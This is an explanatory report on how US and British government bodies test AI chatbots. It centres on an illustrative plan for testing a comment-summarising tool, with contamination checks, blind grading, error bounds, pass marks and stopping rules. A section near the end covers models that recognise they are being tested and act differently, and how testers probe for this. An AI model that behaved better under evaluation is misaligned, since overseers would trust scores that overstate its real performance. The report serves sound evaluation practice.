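Britain's Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot that answers the public's questions from official web pages, and published the results of the first tests in January 2024. Nearly 70% of users found the answers useful, but the team judged that they weren't accurate enough for a government website and kept testing before any general launch. If the team had measured only usefulness, it could have taken the result as a reason to go ahead.

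### Who tests, who publishes and who can stop a model

GSA tests the models, negotiates the prices and now charges agencies to use the platform. These jobs can conflict, since a bad report makes a product harder to sell. Gruenbaum praised the Grok agreement's value to the government when GSA announced it, and he also answered for the critical report. GSA's testers seem to have reported their findings frankly despite this arrangement, but officials with an interest in the sale could decide how to respond to the results.

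A separate evaluator could reduce this conflict, and the centre at NIST was a natural choice, but its own independence is now in doubt. In November 2026, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an earlier report, based on a White House official, that three senior staff would move there. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* says critics fear officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre has a $10 million annual budget, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. None of the reports says that anyone has changed a finding.

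The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress asked why. GSA has published even less. When it announced the agreement with NIST, GSA did not answer questions about its current tests, its scoring or whether it would release the results, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. Hickok objects that the public can't see the evaluations agencies are supposed to carry out, or learn how the government versions of models differ from the public ones.

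GSA has reasons to keep some of this secret. People can use a full red-teaming report to learn how to attack a model, and developers could train on any test questions GSA released. GSA could still publish the scores, the number of cases and the pass mark. The British evaluations of Consult and CAT include enough detail for readers to disagree with their conclusions.

US officials have the legal power to act on a bad result. Branch, an advocate at the group Public Citizen, argues in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment* that existing White House guidance already lets agencies suspend a model when new evidence shows risks they can't manage. GSA's newest contract terms also let the government assess a model and suspend its use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

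Branch wants the government to suspend Grok until it passes a full review. He relies mainly on sexualised images that Grok produced for the public, so an office that uses a text-only version to draft letters might reasonably see less risk. He also rejects the objection that every model has flaws, because flaws in other models don't excuse a serious failure in Grok. That reasoning is right for setting a minimum standard, but agencies also need to compare the models that meet it before choosing one.

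The government can remove a model quickly for reasons unrelated to testing. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. GSA cited the president's directive, not a test result, when it removed Claude from USAi and its purchasing schedule. In August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's related actions against Anthropic were illegal.

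GSA removed Claude for political reasons after it had been admitted to USAi, and kept Grok on sale even though it had reportedly failed the tests. The evaluations did not settle whether agencies could buy either model. GSA could give its tests more weight, without banning any model, by announcing in advance what happens when a model fails. The mildest rule would be to send the test report to every agency before it buys the model and require a named official there to explain in writing why the model is acceptable for the intended task.

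## How can an agency test a model for one analytical task?

An official who has to justify using a model for one task needs evidence from that task. Suppose a housing agency wants a tool that summarises public comments on a proposed rule and drafts a briefing for the official who will decide whether to issue the rule. This section's illustrative test plan combines published methods but is not an official procedure. The agency and its pass marks are fictional.

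Most of the methods come from two sets of guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduces a voluntary draft guide for technical staff on choosing what to measure, running the tests and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on that draft. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain.

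Both documents deal with automated tests. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) notes that these tests suit structured tasks with verifiable answers better than subjective ones. A comment summary falls between the two. Software can check whether the summary mentions a particular objection, but a lawyer has to judge whether it states the objection fairly.

### The costliest error

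The agency first writes down who will use the output and which error would do the most damage. Here, the lawyers will use the summary to decide which arguments the final rule must answer. The most damaging error would be to leave out an objection, because a court could strike down the rule if the agency fails to answer that objection.

Omissions also seem to be the more common error in tools like this. When people corrected Consult's labels on the British benefits consultation, they added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, according to the Incubator for AI.

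The agency has to define a miss precisely enough that two people would apply the definition the same way. It could count an objection as missed if a lawyer who read only the summary would not know that the agency had to answer the objection in the rule. For example, if a landlord argues that the agency's cost estimate leaves out inspection fees, the summary "some landlords were concerned about costs" misses the objection.

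The agency scores two other errors separately: claims in the briefing that the comments don't support, and assessments that shift towards the official's view. If it averaged all three scores, a good score for sourcing could hide a missing objection.

### Building the test from closed consultations

The housing agency follows Ascher's suggestion to test on past rulemakings and collects 40 closed consultations. If it has too few of its own, it can add other agencies' published comments on similar rules. The files should be as messy as those the model will later handle, with scanned letters, long attachments and thousands of near-identical campaign emails.

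The agency's published replies show which objections it noticed at the time, but they may be incomplete. Two experts therefore read each file and independently list the significant objections before seeing the tool's output. The agency should also include some rules that a court struck down over an unanswered comment, since the judgment identifies an objection that the staff missed.

Staff will want to adjust the tool's prompt, and they need files for this that are separate from those in the final test. The International Network calls adjusting a tool on the same data as the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and the rest for the final test. It adds that the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. This agency will change only a prompt and a few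 settings, so it uses two consultations for exploration, eight for adjustments and 30 for the final test. It keeps all questions about a consultation in the same set, because splitting them between sets would reveal the answers.

### Has the model already seen the outcome?

Final rules are public, and their preambles describe the comments. A model that learned a preamble in training could list the objections without reading the comments, but it couldn't do that for a new rule.

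To check for this, testers give the model only the name of each rule, without documents or web search, and ask what people objected to. Some correct answers will be guesses, since landlords nearly always object to costs. Testers can measure how good these guesses are by asking the same question about a consultation that has just closed. If the model does much better on an old rule, they drop that rule from the test.

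This check can miss some cases, because a model may recall a preamble only when it is given the comments. Testers therefore also write one new objection for each file and add it as an extra comment. The model can't have seen this objection in training, so it can find it only by reading the file. The testers should also compare scores on older and newer consultations, because much higher scores on the older ones would suggest that the model remembers them.

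Web search stays off during the test because the model could otherwise look up the final rule. Smith reports that NIST's centre treats internet access as a particularly consequential choice for this reason.

The agency must also keep the test files secret so that it can use them in later tests. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has begun its own testing programme that keeps the test data from developers, starting with models that handle images as well as text. An agency that uses a commercial model has to send its files to the vendor's servers to run the test, so the contract should forbid the vendor from training on them.

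### Running the whole tool

In the final test, testers use the tool as staff will, with the same system prompt, retrieval and method of splitting long files. They upload the original comments because a cleaned-up version would hide problems with scans and attachments.

An agency can use existing software for some of the testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework with ready-made parts for loading test cases, running a model and scoring the answers. It also keeps logs that testers can read, and can use a model to grade answers. It comes with more than 200 evaluations, but the agency would still have to add its own consultations and connect its tool.

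The International Network advises evaluators to start with small runs to catch bugs, then save the full inputs and outputs, model version, provider and settings. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model with different length limits, or one may serve a compressed version that performs worse.

The agency runs each consultation through the tool five times. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, explains why one run is not enough. If a tool always misses objections in scanned letters, the agency can fix or work around the problem, but staff can't predict where a tool will fail if it misses different objections each time, even though its average score may be the same. The researchers used five runs per task in their study of 14 models and found that consistency and similar qualities had improved much less than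 accuracy.

The test should use whatever temperature staff will use. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary between runs, partly because of how providers process requests in batches, so running each file once may not be enough. Miller (2024) also warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that lowering the temperature can change the average score or make it less precise.

### Three ways to make the test harder

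The plain request for a summary won't reveal every weakness, so the testers add harder versions.

Testers write some requests in pairs. The neutral version might be "What do small landlords say about the rule?" and the leading version "The secretary is confident that small landlords support the rule. What do they say about it?" The testers compare the model's answers to the two versions to calculate the flip rate, which is how often the answers differ. They also repeat the neutral request to see how often the answer changes by chance.

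To check for truncation, the testers also put the objection they wrote for each file on the first page of a long attachment, then in the middle, then on the last page.

Third, the testers add questions that the tool can't answer from the comments, such as how many of the landlords who wrote in own more than ten homes. The correct response is that the comments don't include this information. The testers mix these with questions that the tool can answer from the comments, because otherwise a tool that always declined would get full marks.

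Not all of these variations count as new evidence. An agency that tests one objection at three positions in the same file learns how the tool handles that file, but much less about how it handles other consultations.

### Blind grading

For the main test, the experts' lists contain ten significant objections from each of the 30 consultations, or 300 in all. Two graders who did not write the lists receive two summaries of each consultation, one by the tool and an older one by staff. The summaries are in the same format and in random order, and the graders are not told which is which. They check which objections each summary includes, and a third expert settles any disagreements.

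Grading the staff's work as well gives the agency a fair comparison. If staff missed ten of the 300 objections and the tool missed six, the tool's misses look less alarming. Mixing in staff work also means that graders can't assume a machine wrote the text, which could make them unusually harsh or lenient.

Some apparent errors will be mistakes in the lists, so the agency should recheck the cases where the tool seems to have failed. It should also recheck a random sample of the cases the tool seemed to get right, because rechecking only the apparent failures can raise the tool's score but never lower it.

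People should grade the final test, but a model grader could save time while staff are still adjusting the prompt. The agency would first have to compare the model's grades with the experts' on a sample.

### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose the tool finds all 300 objections in the run that counts. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the *n* checks are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

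*p* ≈ 3/*n* = 3/300 = 1%

A tool that misses 1% of objections would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The usual formula for the standard error of a score, √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), doesn't capture this uncertainty, because it gives an error of zero when the share of correct answers *s* is 1.

The 300 checks aren't independent either, because they come from only 30 consultations. If the tool can't read a badly scanned file, it may miss all ten objections in it. Statisticians adjust for this with a design effect, which depends on the number of checks per file, *m*, and on how strongly results within a file are correlated, *ρ*:

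design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With ten checks per file and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 checks are then equivalent to about 300/3.7 = 81 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3/81 = 3.7%.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. If it were 1, the test would be equivalent to only 30 independent checks, and the bound would be 10%. A test with no errors can't show how errors cluster, so the agency has to estimate the correlation from the files it used for adjustments. When a test contains errors, the agency can calculate the clustered standard error directly. Miller did this for a reading test with several questions per passage and got a figure three times as large as the ordinary standard error.

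Adding files helps more than adding questions about each file. If the agency took five objections from each of 60 consultations, it would still make 300 checks, but the design effect would be 2.2 and the bound would be 2.2%. However, the experts would have to read twice as many files.

The bound also applies only to consultations like the ones in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. If a model gets a perfect score, its accuracy on the fixed set is known exactly, but its accuracy on the wider set is still uncertain. If the largest test file has 5,000 comments, the result is weak evidence of how the model will perform on a rule that attracts 200,000.

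Even a 1% miss rate could be too high for this task. If each new rule draws 50 significant objections and the misses are independent, a tool with that rate omits at least one objection from 39% of its summaries. No affordable test could show that the tool is safe to use without people also reading the comments, so the agency decides that its lawyers will keep reading them. The tool will sort the comments, give the lawyers a list to compare with their own, and draft the briefing.

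### Setting the pass marks first

The agency sets its pass marks before anyone runs the final test.

| Check | Cases | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Significant objections in the summary | 10 for each of 30 consultations | At most 6 missed |
| Claims in the briefing | 20 from each of 30 briefings | At most 12 unsupported, with no invented sources |
| Neutral and leading requests | 3 pairs for each consultation | At most 3 more changed assessments than when the neutral request is repeated |
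| New objection in three positions | 1 for each consultation | Found in all three positions in at least 29 consultations |
| Questions the comments can't answer | 2 for each consultation, mixed with 2 answerable ones | At least 57 of 60 correct on each kind |

The agency allows six missed objections because a limit of zero would reject many good tools. A tool that misses only one objection in 200 would fail 78% of the time. One missed objection could defeat a rule, so allowing six is tolerable only because the lawyers will also read the comments. The lawyers won't catch every error in the briefing, so the agency also limits those errors.

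The International Network recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the experiments and a draft of the results report before the test begins. The draft can leave blanks for the numbers and state what the agency will do if the tool fails. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a tool for months may find reasons not to count the miss that would make it fail.

If the tool fails and staff use the errors to improve the prompt, those 30 consultations are no longer suitable for a final test, and the agency needs new ones. Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. A poor tool with a 20% chance of passing has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

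Staff can also tune a tool so closely to a test that its score improves more than its work does. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a NIST draft warns of this. It appears to be the draft that NIST introduces in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) to help organisations design assessments around their own goals.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The International Network lists this among the common problems in evaluations, and notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. The tool might handle a test file more carefully than real comments if the file is too neat to look real.

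The objections that the testers wrote are the most likely to show the model that it is being tested, so they should copy the style of real comments, including spelling mistakes. The test should also use the same account and system prompt that staff use, and no file should have "test" in its name.

The testers can then search the logs for reasoning that mentions an evaluation and report how many cases contain it, though finding none is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. They can check more directly by running the same files again and telling the model in the prompt that the request is part of an evaluation. If the tool then misses fewer objections, its ordinary test score may also be too high, because the model could have recognised the ordinary test from subtler signs. If the results are the same, recognising a test may not change the model's behaviour, or the model may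 have recognised the first test too.

Live work provides better evidence than a test. If 2% of the briefing's claims were unsupported in the test but 6% are in daily use, the test underestimated the error rate. The model may have recognised the test, or the new comments may be harder to summarise.

### From the test to daily use

If the tool passes, the agency tries it alongside the staff's normal work. On the next three consultations, the lawyers analyse the comments without seeing the tool's output, and the agency then compares their analysis with the tool's. The outcomes of these consultations haven't been published yet, so the model can't have been trained on them. This takes longer than correcting the tool's labels, as the Scottish experts did with Consult, but it gives a less biased comparison.

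If the trial goes well, one team starts using the tool on small consultations, and each claim in the briefing links to the comments behind it. The agency extends the tool to larger consultations only after checking the results. The British benefits department similarly had people review Consult's labels on a sample of responses before deciding whether to use it on all of them. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning evaluations, warns that some problems appear only in realistic use over time.

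The agency repeats the final test whenever the vendor changes the model. It should compare the two versions objection by objection, as Miller recommends. Suppose the old version missed 6 of the 300 objections, and the new one misses the same 6 plus 6 more. Comparing only the totals gives an increase of 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the increase could be chance. Comparing objection by objection narrows the interval to between 0.4 and 3.6, which suggests that the new version is worse. Both intervals ignore clustering, and the evidence would be much weaker if all six new misses came from one file.

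Vendors don't always announce changes to their models. The agency can ask for notice in the contract and run about 20 fixed questions every week. A sudden change in the answers would be a reason to repeat the full test.

The last part of the plan is a stopping rule. The agency pauses the tool immediately if it omits a significant objection and the lawyers don't catch the omission before the briefing reaches the deciding official. For less serious errors, a specialist checks 100 random claims from the briefings every month, and the agency pauses the tool if six or more are unsupported. If the true rate of unsupported claims is still 2%, the check will trigger a pause by chance in fewer than 2% of months, or a little less than once in five years. If the rate has risen to 8%, the check has about an 80% chance of catching the increase in the first month.

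### What the test costs

Nearly all of the cost is people's time. If an expert needs 15 hours to read one consultation and list its objections, two experts need 1,200 hours for all 40, which is about eight months of full-time work for one person. If each file has 500,000 tokens, running the model five times on 30 files uses 75 million tokens, which would cost $375 at an assumed price of $5 per million.

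A large department could recover the cost of the test quickly. The Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year and estimates that using its tool for all of them could save £1.5 million to £4 million annually. An agency with two consultations a year might spend more on the test than the tool saves. It could share a test set with similar agencies, or test on only ten consultations and accept a weaker result. With ten checks per consultation and the same correlation, a perfect score would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 11%.

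For short comments, checking every response may take less time than proving that the checks are unnecessary. The Incubator for AI found that reviewers of the benefits consultation took a median of 19 seconds to check Consult's labels on a response. The average was probably higher, because more than a fifth of the responses took a minute or longer. But even at a minute each, checking 10,000 responses would take 167 hours, about a seventh of the time the experts need to prepare the test.
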